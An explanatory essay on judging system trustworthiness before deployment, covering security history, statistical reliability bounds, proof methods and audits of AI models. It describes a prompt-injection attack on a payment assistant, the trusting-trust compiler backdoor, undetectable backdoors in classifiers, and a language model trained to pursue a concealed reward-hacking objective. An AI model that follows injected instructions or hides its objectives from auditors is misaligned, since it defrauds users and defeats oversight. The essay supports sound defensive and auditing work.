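# Designing systems so that their trustworthiness can be judged in advance

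## Two ways to become confident in a system before it is used

The trustworthiness of a computer system is the set of properties that justify relying on it for a stated purpose. People usually have to judge it before the system goes into use, because after that its mistakes affect whoever relied on it. Engineers can do this in two broad ways. They can examine the finished system by running it on test cases, reading its code, or paying people to attack it. Or they can build the system from the start so that they can argue soundly about everything it is able to do, including in situations nobody tried. Computer scientists have considered this choice since about 1970, first for shared military computers and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI).

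### Trust, trustworthiness and justified confidence

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a person's decision to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as the properties of the system that would justify that decision. People rely on untrustworthy systems, and they leave trustworthy ones unused because they cannot see how those systems work. A friendlier interface can raise trust without changing the rest of the system, so a survey showing that users are satisfied is poor evidence of trustworthiness.

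Reliabilism offers one account of when confidence in a system is justified. In this family of theories, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to be right. Ferrario applies the idea to AI in *Through the Sands of Time*, using credences, which are beliefs held with a degree of confidence. He calls a credence "vindicated" when the trustworthiness users perceive in a system matches its actual trustworthiness. A credence is justified if and only if it results from an assessment process that tends to produce a high proportion of vindicated credences.

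Suppose that trustworthiness simply meant the share of tasks a system handles properly. An assessor who puts the share at 0.9, when it really is 0.9, has a vindicated credence. If the assessor guessed, the credence is still unjustified, because guessing does not usually produce the right number. On this account, justification therefore depends on the assessment method, and specifically on how many of the systems that pass the assessment turn out to deserve it. That can be hard to determine. Ferrario holds that developers measure actual trustworthiness during design and that it is generally unknown after deployment, which leaves users of a method without the figures they need to check it. He also ties trustworthiness to a moment in time, so a credence that was justified for one version of a system may not be justified for the next.

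### The vocabulary of assurance

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification is what users and society need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) repeats the usual mnemonic in its glossary: did I build the system right, and did I build the right system? A payment program can pass verification but fail validation if it follows its specification and still pays the same invoice twice, because nobody thought to write down that it shouldn't. Assurance is the whole work of producing justified confidence that a system has a stated property, and it needs both verification and validation.

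*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards fixed beforehand. In its best-known example, the news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, a program that the US justice system used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. A wider definition is more useful for comparing methods, so here an audit means any assessment of an existing system by testing or inspection, whether its developer or an outsider carries it out. This includes red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders give internal audits less credence, partly because companies seldom publish the results.

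### What the evidence rests on

An auditor looks for faults in a system as it stands. A designer who wants assurance can choose the system's structure, programming language, training data and limits on what it may do, so that it is possible to make an argument about its whole behaviour. Engineers call such an argument, when written down, an assurance case.

Auditing, like design, can provide evidence about a system before it is deployed. Red teams routinely attack products before release, and the European Union's AI Act provides for independent organisations, called notified bodies, to examine certain high-risk AI systems before they reach the market. Auditors and designers rely on different evidence, however. Auditors try some cases, read some parts of the system, and infer from these what the rest is like, so they can miss the case that matters. Designers argue from the structure of the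 system and from what engineers call the trusted base, which is the set of parts and assumptions that must be right for the argument to hold. Even if their reasoning is flawless, an assumption may be false, or the specification may leave out the thing people cared about.

Most projects combine both approaches. Someone has to check that the system as built matches the design, often by testing it. Developers can also design a system to be easier to audit, with logs and traceable data. Verma and colleagues call this property auditability.

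### An assistant that reads mail and sends payments

A small company might use an assistant that reads its incoming mail, picks out the invoices and pays them. The assistant is built around a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. The model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from data and was not written line by line by a programmer. Anyone can send the company a message, and some messages will contain prompt injection, which is hidden instructions intended to redirect the assistant, for instance to pay a stranger's account and then delete the message.

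An auditor would test the assistant as it stands by sending it mail. She would mix honest invoices with forged ones, hide instructions in footers and attachments, try other languages, and let a red team improvise attacks. She would then count the wrong payments. If the assistant makes any, she has proved that it is unsafe for this use and shown its developers where to look. If it makes none, she knows only how it behaved on the messages she sent.

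A designer would split the assistant into two components. The one that reads mail has no access to the bank and can only fill in a form with fields for the payee, amount and invoice number. The other, called a guard, is a short ordinary program with no learning in it. It reads the form and pays only if the payee is on a list the owner has approved and the amount is under a limit. It holds anything else for the owner. The designer can then claim that no message, including those no red team would think of, can cause a payment to an account off the list. The claim holds if the guard's code is right, the list is right and out of reach of the mail-reading component, and there is no other route to the bank. The parts of the system this claim depends on are the trusted base, which doesn't include the language model and is small enough to check.

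The designer's claim is also narrow. A clever message might still get the assistant to pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived, as long as the sum is under the limit. The claim doesn't cover this, but an auditor who tests the assistant with forged invoices might well discover it.

### The Anderson report

The classic version of this contrast comes from a study for the US Air Force. In the 1960s engineers developed time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals, with their programs and data together in its memory. The Air Force wanted to put users with different security clearances on the same machine, and Roger Schell, an Air Force major, commissioned a panel to find out how. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's conclusion that no commercially available system could keep such users apart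 if one of them was hostile and could write programs.

The Air Force already tested systems with "tiger teams", the red teams of their day, which tried to break in. Every known attempt had succeeded, and one successful attack is enough to prove a system insecure. The panel objected that the results depended on the team's skill, and that if a team found nothing, the system's security would still be unknown. Anderson wrote that a tiger team's activities "can only reveal system flaws". In reliabilist terms, nobody knew how often a system was secure when a tiger team gave up.

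Repairing whatever the teams found did not help much either. The panel described one large system whose owners had made over 250 changes to it after a successful break-in, at a cost of 10 to 15 person-years including the testing. A second team got in with less than one person-week of effort. Schell came to call the approach "penetrate and patch", and, as MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount, he thought it grossly inadequate. The panel put prices on the alternatives:

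| What the Air Force does | Cost per system | Cost for an attacker to get in |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigns and rebuilds | $10 million | "blocked" |

By these figures, spending half a million dollars on repairs raises the attacker's cost by $5,000. The first two rows drew on experience with real break-ins. The last row was what the panel hoped for, because no such system existed and the panel was asking for money to build a prototype.

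*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The study equated this last requirement with saying that the mechanism "must be capable of being proved to be correct".

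The panel showed what the requirements rule out by applying them to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off, so the mechanism did not run on every attempt. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, and nobody could analyse it completely. Nor was it protected against tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

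The remedy was to move the security functions into a security kernel, a small core beneath the rest of the operating system. Programmers could then make mistakes outside the kernel without endangering security. A demonstration kernel that the Mitre Corporation later built for the Air Force had about 1,000 instructions, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. The panel's method was to define "secure" in a mathematical model, design a kernel that demonstrably conforms to the model, and then write code that conforms to the design. Schell pointed out that an evaluator would then only have to verify that the kernel implements the model, instead of imagining an almost endless number of attacks. The guard in the mail assistant is a reference monitor for money, and the same three requirements apply to it.

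Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency had made a similar argument at a 1967 conference. He said that designers should keep the critical code of a shared system small, so that confidence in the system could rest on a few well-tested units. The panel treated some conditions as outside the reference monitor's scope. It assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that the building and the communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works.

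The model could also leave something out. The most influential one, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at Mitre, had essentially two rules: a program may not read information above its clearance, and it may not write what it has read into a less secret file. Researchers soon found ways around both. Without breaking either rule, a program with top-secret clearance can open and close an unclassified file in a pattern, and a program without clearance can read the pattern, bit by bit, from whether the system refuses its own requests to write to that file. Developers in the 1970s found that they could slow such "covert channels" but could not in practice remove them all. The kernel could therefore follow the model exactly and still leak secrets, a failure of validation that verification could not have caught.

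### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into an official standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It sorted systems into four divisions, from D, for minimal protection, up to A. It separated the security features a system must have from the assurance that those features work. For division C and the lower part of division B, assurance came mostly from testing. Above that, the developer had to supply an argument. Class B2 required a documented formal model of the security policy, and B3 required a convincing argument that the specification of the trusted parts agreed with the model. For the top class, A1, called "Verified Design", MacKenzie and Pottinger explain that the developer had to use an approved verification program to show, by formal and informal techniques, that the specification was consistent with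 the model.

A1 did not require proof that the running code matched the specification. Officials had expected to add a class A2 that would, but never did because such proofs took too much skilled labor. On the Encrypted Packet Interface, a security program of just over 4,000 lines, trained specialists had verified perhaps two to six lines per working day, and fewer than 200 people had the training. Even proofs of a design were laborious. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, needed tedious manual analysis where the tools were inadequate. Products of this kind later fared poorly in the market.

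Researchers openly disputed whether a design proof deserved the name. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem-proving programs, called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued that a program with a verified design is unworthy of trust until somebody shows that the program implements the design. Peter Neumann, of the research institute SRI, replied in effect that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, that work on design flaws brings the earliest benefits, and that by the time anyone has proved a whole system, the vendor is three or four versions ahead. Boyer and Moore have the stronger case about what one may conclude from a design proof, since an A1 argument covers only the design and confidence in the code has to come from something else. Neumann may well have been right about where scarce specialists should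 spend their time.

### The Singapore Consensus

Plans for AI research now divide the work in the same way. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts research on the safety of general-purpose AI systems into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how severe and how likely a system's harms are. Development follows what Casper and Mindermann describe as the classic framework of safety engineering, which is to specify the behaviour, design a system to match, and verify that it does. Control covers monitoring and intervention once a system exists. The fourth area is the resilience of society when prevention fails.

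Audits come under risk assessment. Casper and Mindermann call AI auditing a developing but still immature field. Laboratory results translate poorly to real use, and some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested. The two areas do not divide exactly into auditing and design, however. Red-teaming groups of AI agents (programs that plan and act with little human oversight) falls under verification, because the testers are checking a system against its specification.

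Both risk assessment and design would cover a mail assistant with access to a bank account. Risk assessment includes benchmarks that predict how reliably such an agent works outside the laboratory, and design includes defences against prompt injection. The first of the ten principles in the companion report on agents is least privilege, which means that a program should have only the access its task requires. In the restructured assistant, the component that reads the mail has no access to the bank.

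## What theory says about testing and inspecting a finished system

The Air Force's panel complained that when a tiger team found nothing, nobody knew how secure the system was. Statisticians can draw a firmer conclusion from a run of tests without failures, provided the tests resemble real use. They treat the system as something that receives a series of demands, such as messages to an assistant or alarms that should make a protection system shut down a reactor. They then try to put an upper limit on the failure probability per demand, the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from its expected pattern of use.

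### How much a clean run proves

If this probability is p, the system handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p. If a tester picks n demands independently and at random from the expected pattern of use, the system handles all of them correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures, the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the system handles all n demands correctly, she can claim 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n.

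If a system handles 300 demands without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 demands. To claim less than one failure in 10,000, they need about 30,000 demands without a failure (29,956 by exact calculation). A claim ten times as strong takes about ten times as many tests. For systems that run continuously, testers count hours instead of demands. To show with the same confidence that such a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

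Some engineers do need figures like this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite the requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems. Regulators excluded software faults from the requirement. The certification document of the time stated that nobody could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, and asked for documented good practice instead.

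In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examined the obvious ways around the problem. One is to use a statistical model to project how the failure rate will drop as programmers find and repair bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each repair improves the program less than the last. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

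Another way around the problem is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers also cannot establish independence for a very reliable system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, which is a thousand times more often than chance would predict. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure.

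Their argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time falls to 1.3 years, though they consider this optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the testing equipment and the method of judging answers are reliable. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though other writers had supposed they did. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts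 that doing so is practical in every case.

### What the bound depends on

Suppose the company with the mail assistant samples 30,000 messages from its ordinary mail, and the assistant pays every invoice among them correctly. The company may claim that the assistant goes wrong on fewer than 1 message in 10,000. If it then takes on foreign suppliers, the mix of messages changes and the tests no longer support the claim. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to measure the "stress" a setting puts on software well enough to convert one result into the other. The tests also no longer support the claim if the developer replaces the language model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explicitly requires that testing use the same version of the software as the claim.

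Tests on ordinary messages don't limit how often the assistant will fail against an adversary, because she chooses which messages to send. Suppose the assistant mishandles one ordinary message in a million. A test on 30,000 messages then has a 97% chance of finding no errors, and the claim that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 10,000 will be true for the kind of mail the company sampled. But a fraudster who discovers what causes the rare mistake can send only messages that trigger it, and her attempts will succeed nearly every time.

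The tests must also be independent of one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with a second unknown, the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, where that chance is 1, the system keeps doing whatever it did on the first demand. It then passes any number of tests with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability of failure on a single demand, so 30,000 tests give no more evidence than one. A tester would come close to this by sending the assistant 30,000 copies of one invoice with the names changed. Salako and Zhao applied their model to a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022),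 shows that further failure-free runs can eventually reduce the confidence of a cautious assessor who starts with weak evidence, because she may take a very long clean run as a sign that the tests are correlated.

The "95%" means that a bad system would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose there are 100 systems, of which 10 never fail and 90 fail slightly more often than 1 time in 10,000. After 30,000 demands each, all 10 good systems and about 4 or 5 of the bad ones have passed, so only about 69% of the systems that passed are good. On Ferrario's account, that share is what would justify an assessor's confidence, and it depends on how many of the systems were good to begin with. People who know how the systems were designed may have evidence about that number, which a tester lacks.

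### Adding evidence from the design

Bayesian statistics can combine the two kinds of evidence. The assessor states a prior, her beliefs about p before the tests, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the results. If she professes complete ignorance, she gains little. Littlewood and Strigini show that after t hours without a failure, such an assessor should expect only an even chance of another t hours without one. She can reach strong confidence after a feasible amount of testing only if she starts with strong beliefs.

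Few assessors can honestly state a full prior, with a probability for every possible value of p. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method that others have since developed under the name of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. For example, she might be 90% sure that p is no more than 1 in 1,000, because the developer followed a demanding standard. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion once the test results are taken into account.

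Suppose the target is 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, and that evidence about the design justifies a 90% prior probability that the system never fails in its intended use. The assessor makes no claim about how the other 10% is distributed, so the method assumes the worst case and places it just above the target. A clean test run is strong evidence against a much larger p, because a system that unreliable would probably have failed. A system with p just above the target also violates the requirement, but it is the most likely of the violating systems to pass the tests.

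The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Confidence of 95% means odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, that the system meets the target. The 90% prior gives odds of 9 to 1 at the start. A system that never fails is certain to pass n tests, whereas one at the bad point passes with probability 0.9999ⁿ, so a clean run raises the odds in the system's favour, by dividing them by 0.9999ⁿ:

odds after the tests = (0.9 / 0.1) ÷ 0.9999ⁿ

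These odds reach 19 to 1 when 0.9999ⁿ falls to 9/19, or about 0.474. Since ln 0.474 is about −0.747, n must be about 7,470 demands, a quarter of what testing alone requires. With a 50% prior, the odds start at 1 to 1, so 0.9999ⁿ must fall to 1/19, which takes about 29,400 demands.

| Prior probability that the system never fails | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
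| 50% | 29,400 |
| 10% | 51,400 |
| (no prior, testing alone) | 30,000 |

So design evidence that gives a system a 50% chance of being perfect hardly reduces the number of tests needed. An assessor who puts that chance at 10%, as in the example of the 100 systems, should demand more tests than the classical formula gives. Only strong design evidence greatly reduces testing. At a 95% chance of perfection no tests are needed, so people ought to be careful about who supplies that figure.

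With this method, a single failure also reduces the assessor's confidence to zero, because it shows that the system isn't perfect and all the remaining probability lies above the target. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, count this as an advantage, because when a product with a reputation for perfection fails, its owners normally withdraw it and look for the fault. To regain confidence after a failure, the assessor would have to defend some belief about systems that are very good but imperfect. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out how detailed such beliefs must be. Without enough detail, the worst-case confidence stays at zero no matter how many successes follow.

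They also show that the number of successful tests needed can depend heavily on the shape of the prior, and that a seemingly neutral prior can be very optimistic. An assessor who considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely needs 4,602 successes to be 99% confident that the next 46 demands will succeed. If she keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p, and assumes the worst within each range, she needs 46,861 successes in one version of the comparison.

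An assessor can also use this kind of prior to estimate how likely a system is to survive its working life. A perfect system never fails, so a 90% chance of perfection guarantees at least a 90% chance of a lifetime without failures. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system in a car model, with a 50% prior of perfection and one year of service without failures. Even in the worst case, the chance that a fleet of the same size gets through another year without failures is then above 80%, compared with the 50% that an assessor who professed ignorance would have given. The worst-case distribution of the probability not assigned to perfection is different for this question, and Strigini and Povyakalo warn against carrying a worst case over from one question to another.

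Engineers have proposed this method for self-driving cars, because demonstrating very low accident rates would take an infeasible number of test miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that earlier calculations left out what people could reasonably expect from the design before road testing. The method could reduce the mileage to a feasible amount, but only for a car that assessors already have good reason to be confident in.

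### Where a 90% prior could come from

One source is a record of earlier products. If a team starts with no idea how often its method succeeds, and has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But the team has to know that the eight earlier products were perfect, when at most it knows that they ran for a long time without failing. It also has to believe that the ninth is the same kind of product, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. To get around the first difficulty, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest claiming only that the earlier products had a p very close to zero. They concede that companies rarely collect the data, although one with good internal records might use the method for its own decisions.

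A team could also estimate how many faults remain. If it expects ten faults in a program before checking, and knows that its checks catch 99% of faults, it should expect 0.1 to remain. If each fault escapes the checks independently, there is about a 90% chance that none remain. But the team can know that its checks catch 99% of faults only if it once knew how many faults there were to catch.

Expert judgement is worse than either. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on safety software sees few products and hardly ever learns the true failure rate of a good one. A machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification looks like the best source of evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often "proved"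 properties turned out to be false.

Aviation certifiers may already rely implicitly on such priors. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) try to explain why certification works even though flight tests are so short. A new type of aircraft might make 1,000 flights before approval, while the whole fleet might make 100 million or more in its lifetime. They suggest that the 71 objectives the most critical software must meet give people confidence that it has no serious faults at all. Flight tests then need only support confidence in the first six months of service, when the fleet is small, and experience from those months supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger. To quantify confidence that software is fault-free, they propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever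 fail because of the relevant kind of flaw, or counting the systems in service that have never failed that way. They acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses.

A justified belief that a system never fails does more than reduce the number of tests needed. It still holds if some kinds of demand become more or less frequent, as long as the range of demands and the correct responses stay the same. It also holds against an adversary, because there is no failing input to find. Testing adds no guaranteed protection against such attacks. In the worked case, the assessor leaves a 10% chance that the system can fail. It might do so only once in a billion demands, which 7,500 tests would almost certainly not reveal but a determined attacker might discover. The assessor's worst-case confidence against such an attacker therefore stays at 90% after the tests.

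### Checking the program itself

Because testing cannot establish that a program is perfect, an auditor might also read the finished program or write a tool to analyze it. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits what such a tool can do. He proved that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written and if some programs have it and others lack it.

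The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Someone with a perfect tool for detecting programs that pay strangers could take any calculation and write a program that carries it out and then pays a stranger. That program pays a stranger if and only if the calculation stops, so applying the tool to it would show whether the calculation stops. Since Turing proved that no algorithm can always do this, the perfect tool cannot exist.

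The theorem rules out a tool that is always right, always gives an answer and accepts any program whatever. It allows tools that give up one of these. A compiler's type checker, for example, rejects every program in which it can't rule out a certain kind of error, including some programs that are harmless. A mathematician may also prove something about one particular program, and programmers can write in a restricted language in which every program stops. (A real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking a tool could go through all its states, but a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² of them.)

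So the limit affects auditors who must check programs as written, while a programmer who wants a proof can write code that a tool can analyze. The guard in the mail assistant, for example, needs one comparison with a list, one with a limit, and no open-ended loops, so a tool can examine every path through it. Trained neural networks are also hard to verify, but Rice's theorem isn't the main reason, because a network of fixed size always finishes its calculation.

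George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) made the division of labour explicit. It describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may touch only its own area of memory. The stranger sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. A tool on the owner's side reads the program and works out a logical formula that holds only if the program is safe, and a second tool checks that the proof proves this formula.

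Finding a proof can take a lot of ingenuity, but checking one is routine, because the checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Finding the proof is therefore done by the person who knows the program best, and the owner needn't trust her or know who she is. If someone alters the program on the way, the proof will normally fail the check, and if it passes, the altered program is safe too. In an earlier study, Necula and Peter Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out network messages inside an operating system. Each filter needed only one check, which took one to three milliseconds, and then ran faster than filters that relied on safety checks while running.

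The trusted base consists of the policy, the two tools and the hardware, and it can be quite small. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Andrew Appel and colleagues describe a version with fewer than 2,700 lines of code, about a tenth of what other such systems needed. But the policy is narrow. A filter that keeps to its own memory may still pick out the wrong messages, and an owner who wants to rule that out has to specify which messages are the right ones.

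### When the source code is honest and the program is not

People who inspect software usually read source code, the text that programmers write, but computers run the executable that a compiler produces from it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can insert malicious code that does not appear in the source.

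Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it translates the program that checks passwords at login, it inserts a secret way in. When it translates a compiler, it inserts both additions into the new one. Once a dishonest programmer has built this compiler, he can delete every trace of the additions from its source code. Anyone who then uses the existing executable to translate the clean source will get a compiler that still contains both. An auditor could find nothing wrong in the source of the login program or the compiler, and her computer could still have the secret way in. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they did not entirely create themselves. He had found the idea in an Air Force critique of an early system, written by Paul Karger and by Roger Schell, who also commissioned the Anderson report.

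David Wheeler's reply, published in 2005 and extended in his 2009 doctoral thesis, uses a second compiler obtained elsewhere. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with this second compiler. The resulting compiler should behave as the source code specifies, but its machine code will differ in detail from the suspect executable because different compilers translate differently. She then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. The output should match the suspect executable bit for bit, provided that the suspect compiler was built from that source code by a copy of itself and that compilation gives the same output every time. If they match, the executable corresponds to its source code. If they differ, something is wrong and she can investigate.

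The second compiler can contain tricks, as long as they don't affect this particular source in the same way as the first compiler's. An attacker would find it hard to corrupt several unrelated compilers consistently. Wheeler proved that the method works under its stated assumptions and carried it out on real compilers, including the widely used GCC. The method shows only that the executable matches the source, so somebody still has to read the source. It also requires a compiler whose translations are exactly repeatable, which developers have to arrange because an auditor cannot add it afterwards.

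### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A trained model has no source code in this sense. Millions or billions of numbers, set during training, determine its behaviour, and a customer who pays another company to train the model receives only those numbers. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues asked in 2022 whether the customer could detect a dishonest trainer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* is about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, for example loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse. In their definition, a trainer with a backdoor holds a secret key that lets him slightly change any input so that the model gives the answer he wants.

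They proved two theorems. The first applies to any classifier, and to a customer who can submit inputs to the model and see its answers. A dishonest trainer can supply a version with a backdoor, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. The two versions therefore score practically the same on any test set. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as do secure web connections and software updates. Few cryptographers doubt this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

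The second theorem concerns a customer who can inspect everything in the finished model and also has the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple networks with a layer of randomly chosen features, no efficient procedure can distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without noticeably better than by guessing. The proof needs stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are, and it doesn't cover the large language models now in use. The theorem still rules out an inspection method that works on every model. It also rules out a general way to certify robustness, meaning to guarantee that no slight change to an input can alter the answer, because a model that can be fooled this way on every input can look the same as one that can be fooled on hardly any.

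Despite both theorems, backdoors may still be detectable in practice. A careless attacker may leave traces, and a developer who trained the model himself is in a different position from a customer. But a customer cannot always rule out a backdoor by repeating the training from the trainer's records, because the second theorem holds even if the trainer followed the agreed procedure on the agreed data, as long as he controlled the random numbers used in training. A contract could require someone else to supply those numbers, but the parties would have to agree to that before training began.

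Two years later Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed that a customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding out whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* relies on structure in the correct answers. In the simplest case the correct answer is a linear function f of the input, so f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A customer who wants the answer for x picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Even if an attacker has prepared x, the model receives only two random inputs. If it is accurate on nearly all random inputs, both answers are probably right, and so is their difference.

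They proved versions of this for cases where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For another mathematically defined class of functions, they showed how to build a replacement model with no backdoor at all. The customer needs only the model's answers, not access to its internals. However, the guarantee applies only to tasks whose correct answers are known beforehand to have the required structure. Nobody has shown that reading invoices is such a task, so the owner of the mail assistant still has to rely on the guard.

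## Experiments in which auditors look for hidden faults in AI models

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no feasible inspection can find certain backdoors, but most faults in AI models aren't hidden with cryptography. Only experiments can show how often auditors find these more ordinary faults, because a developer who audits a new model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit was weak. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and test whether people who don't know what it is can find it.

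In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed the auditing game, an experiment in which auditors look for hidden faults in a model, as a way to check audits. Later researchers have reused their techniques and the model they trained.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Developers train language models partly by scoring their answers. Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever raises this score, whether or not the answer is good, which is known as reward hacking. They then trained the model further to conceal the objective. Three of the four teams of people who investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

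Two techniques from the game have become standard. A chat model continues a transcript, in which it normally writes the assistant's part. An auditor can make it write the user's next message instead. The model learned to conceal its fault when writing as the assistant, so the message it writes as the user may reveal it. An auditor can also remove the chat format, give the model the beginning of an ordinary text, and see how the model continues it.

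Four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of possible teams, the true rate could be anything from about 19% to 99%, at 95% confidence. The game is also hard to repeat, since people who have learned the answer can't play again. And because the only model in the game had a fault, the experiment didn't measure how often auditors would report a fault in a model that had none.

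### Auditors that are themselves AI systems

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, got around the shortage of players by using AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. Its *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, describes an investigator agent that audited the model from the original game. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data, and use interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a neural network. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Success depended on the interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning. Anthropic cautions that it had also used this model to develop the agent, so the figures may not hold for other models.

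Anthropic built another agent to write tests for a behaviour that a researcher names in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent, which was not told what to look for, held hundreds of conversations with a model to search for faults. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

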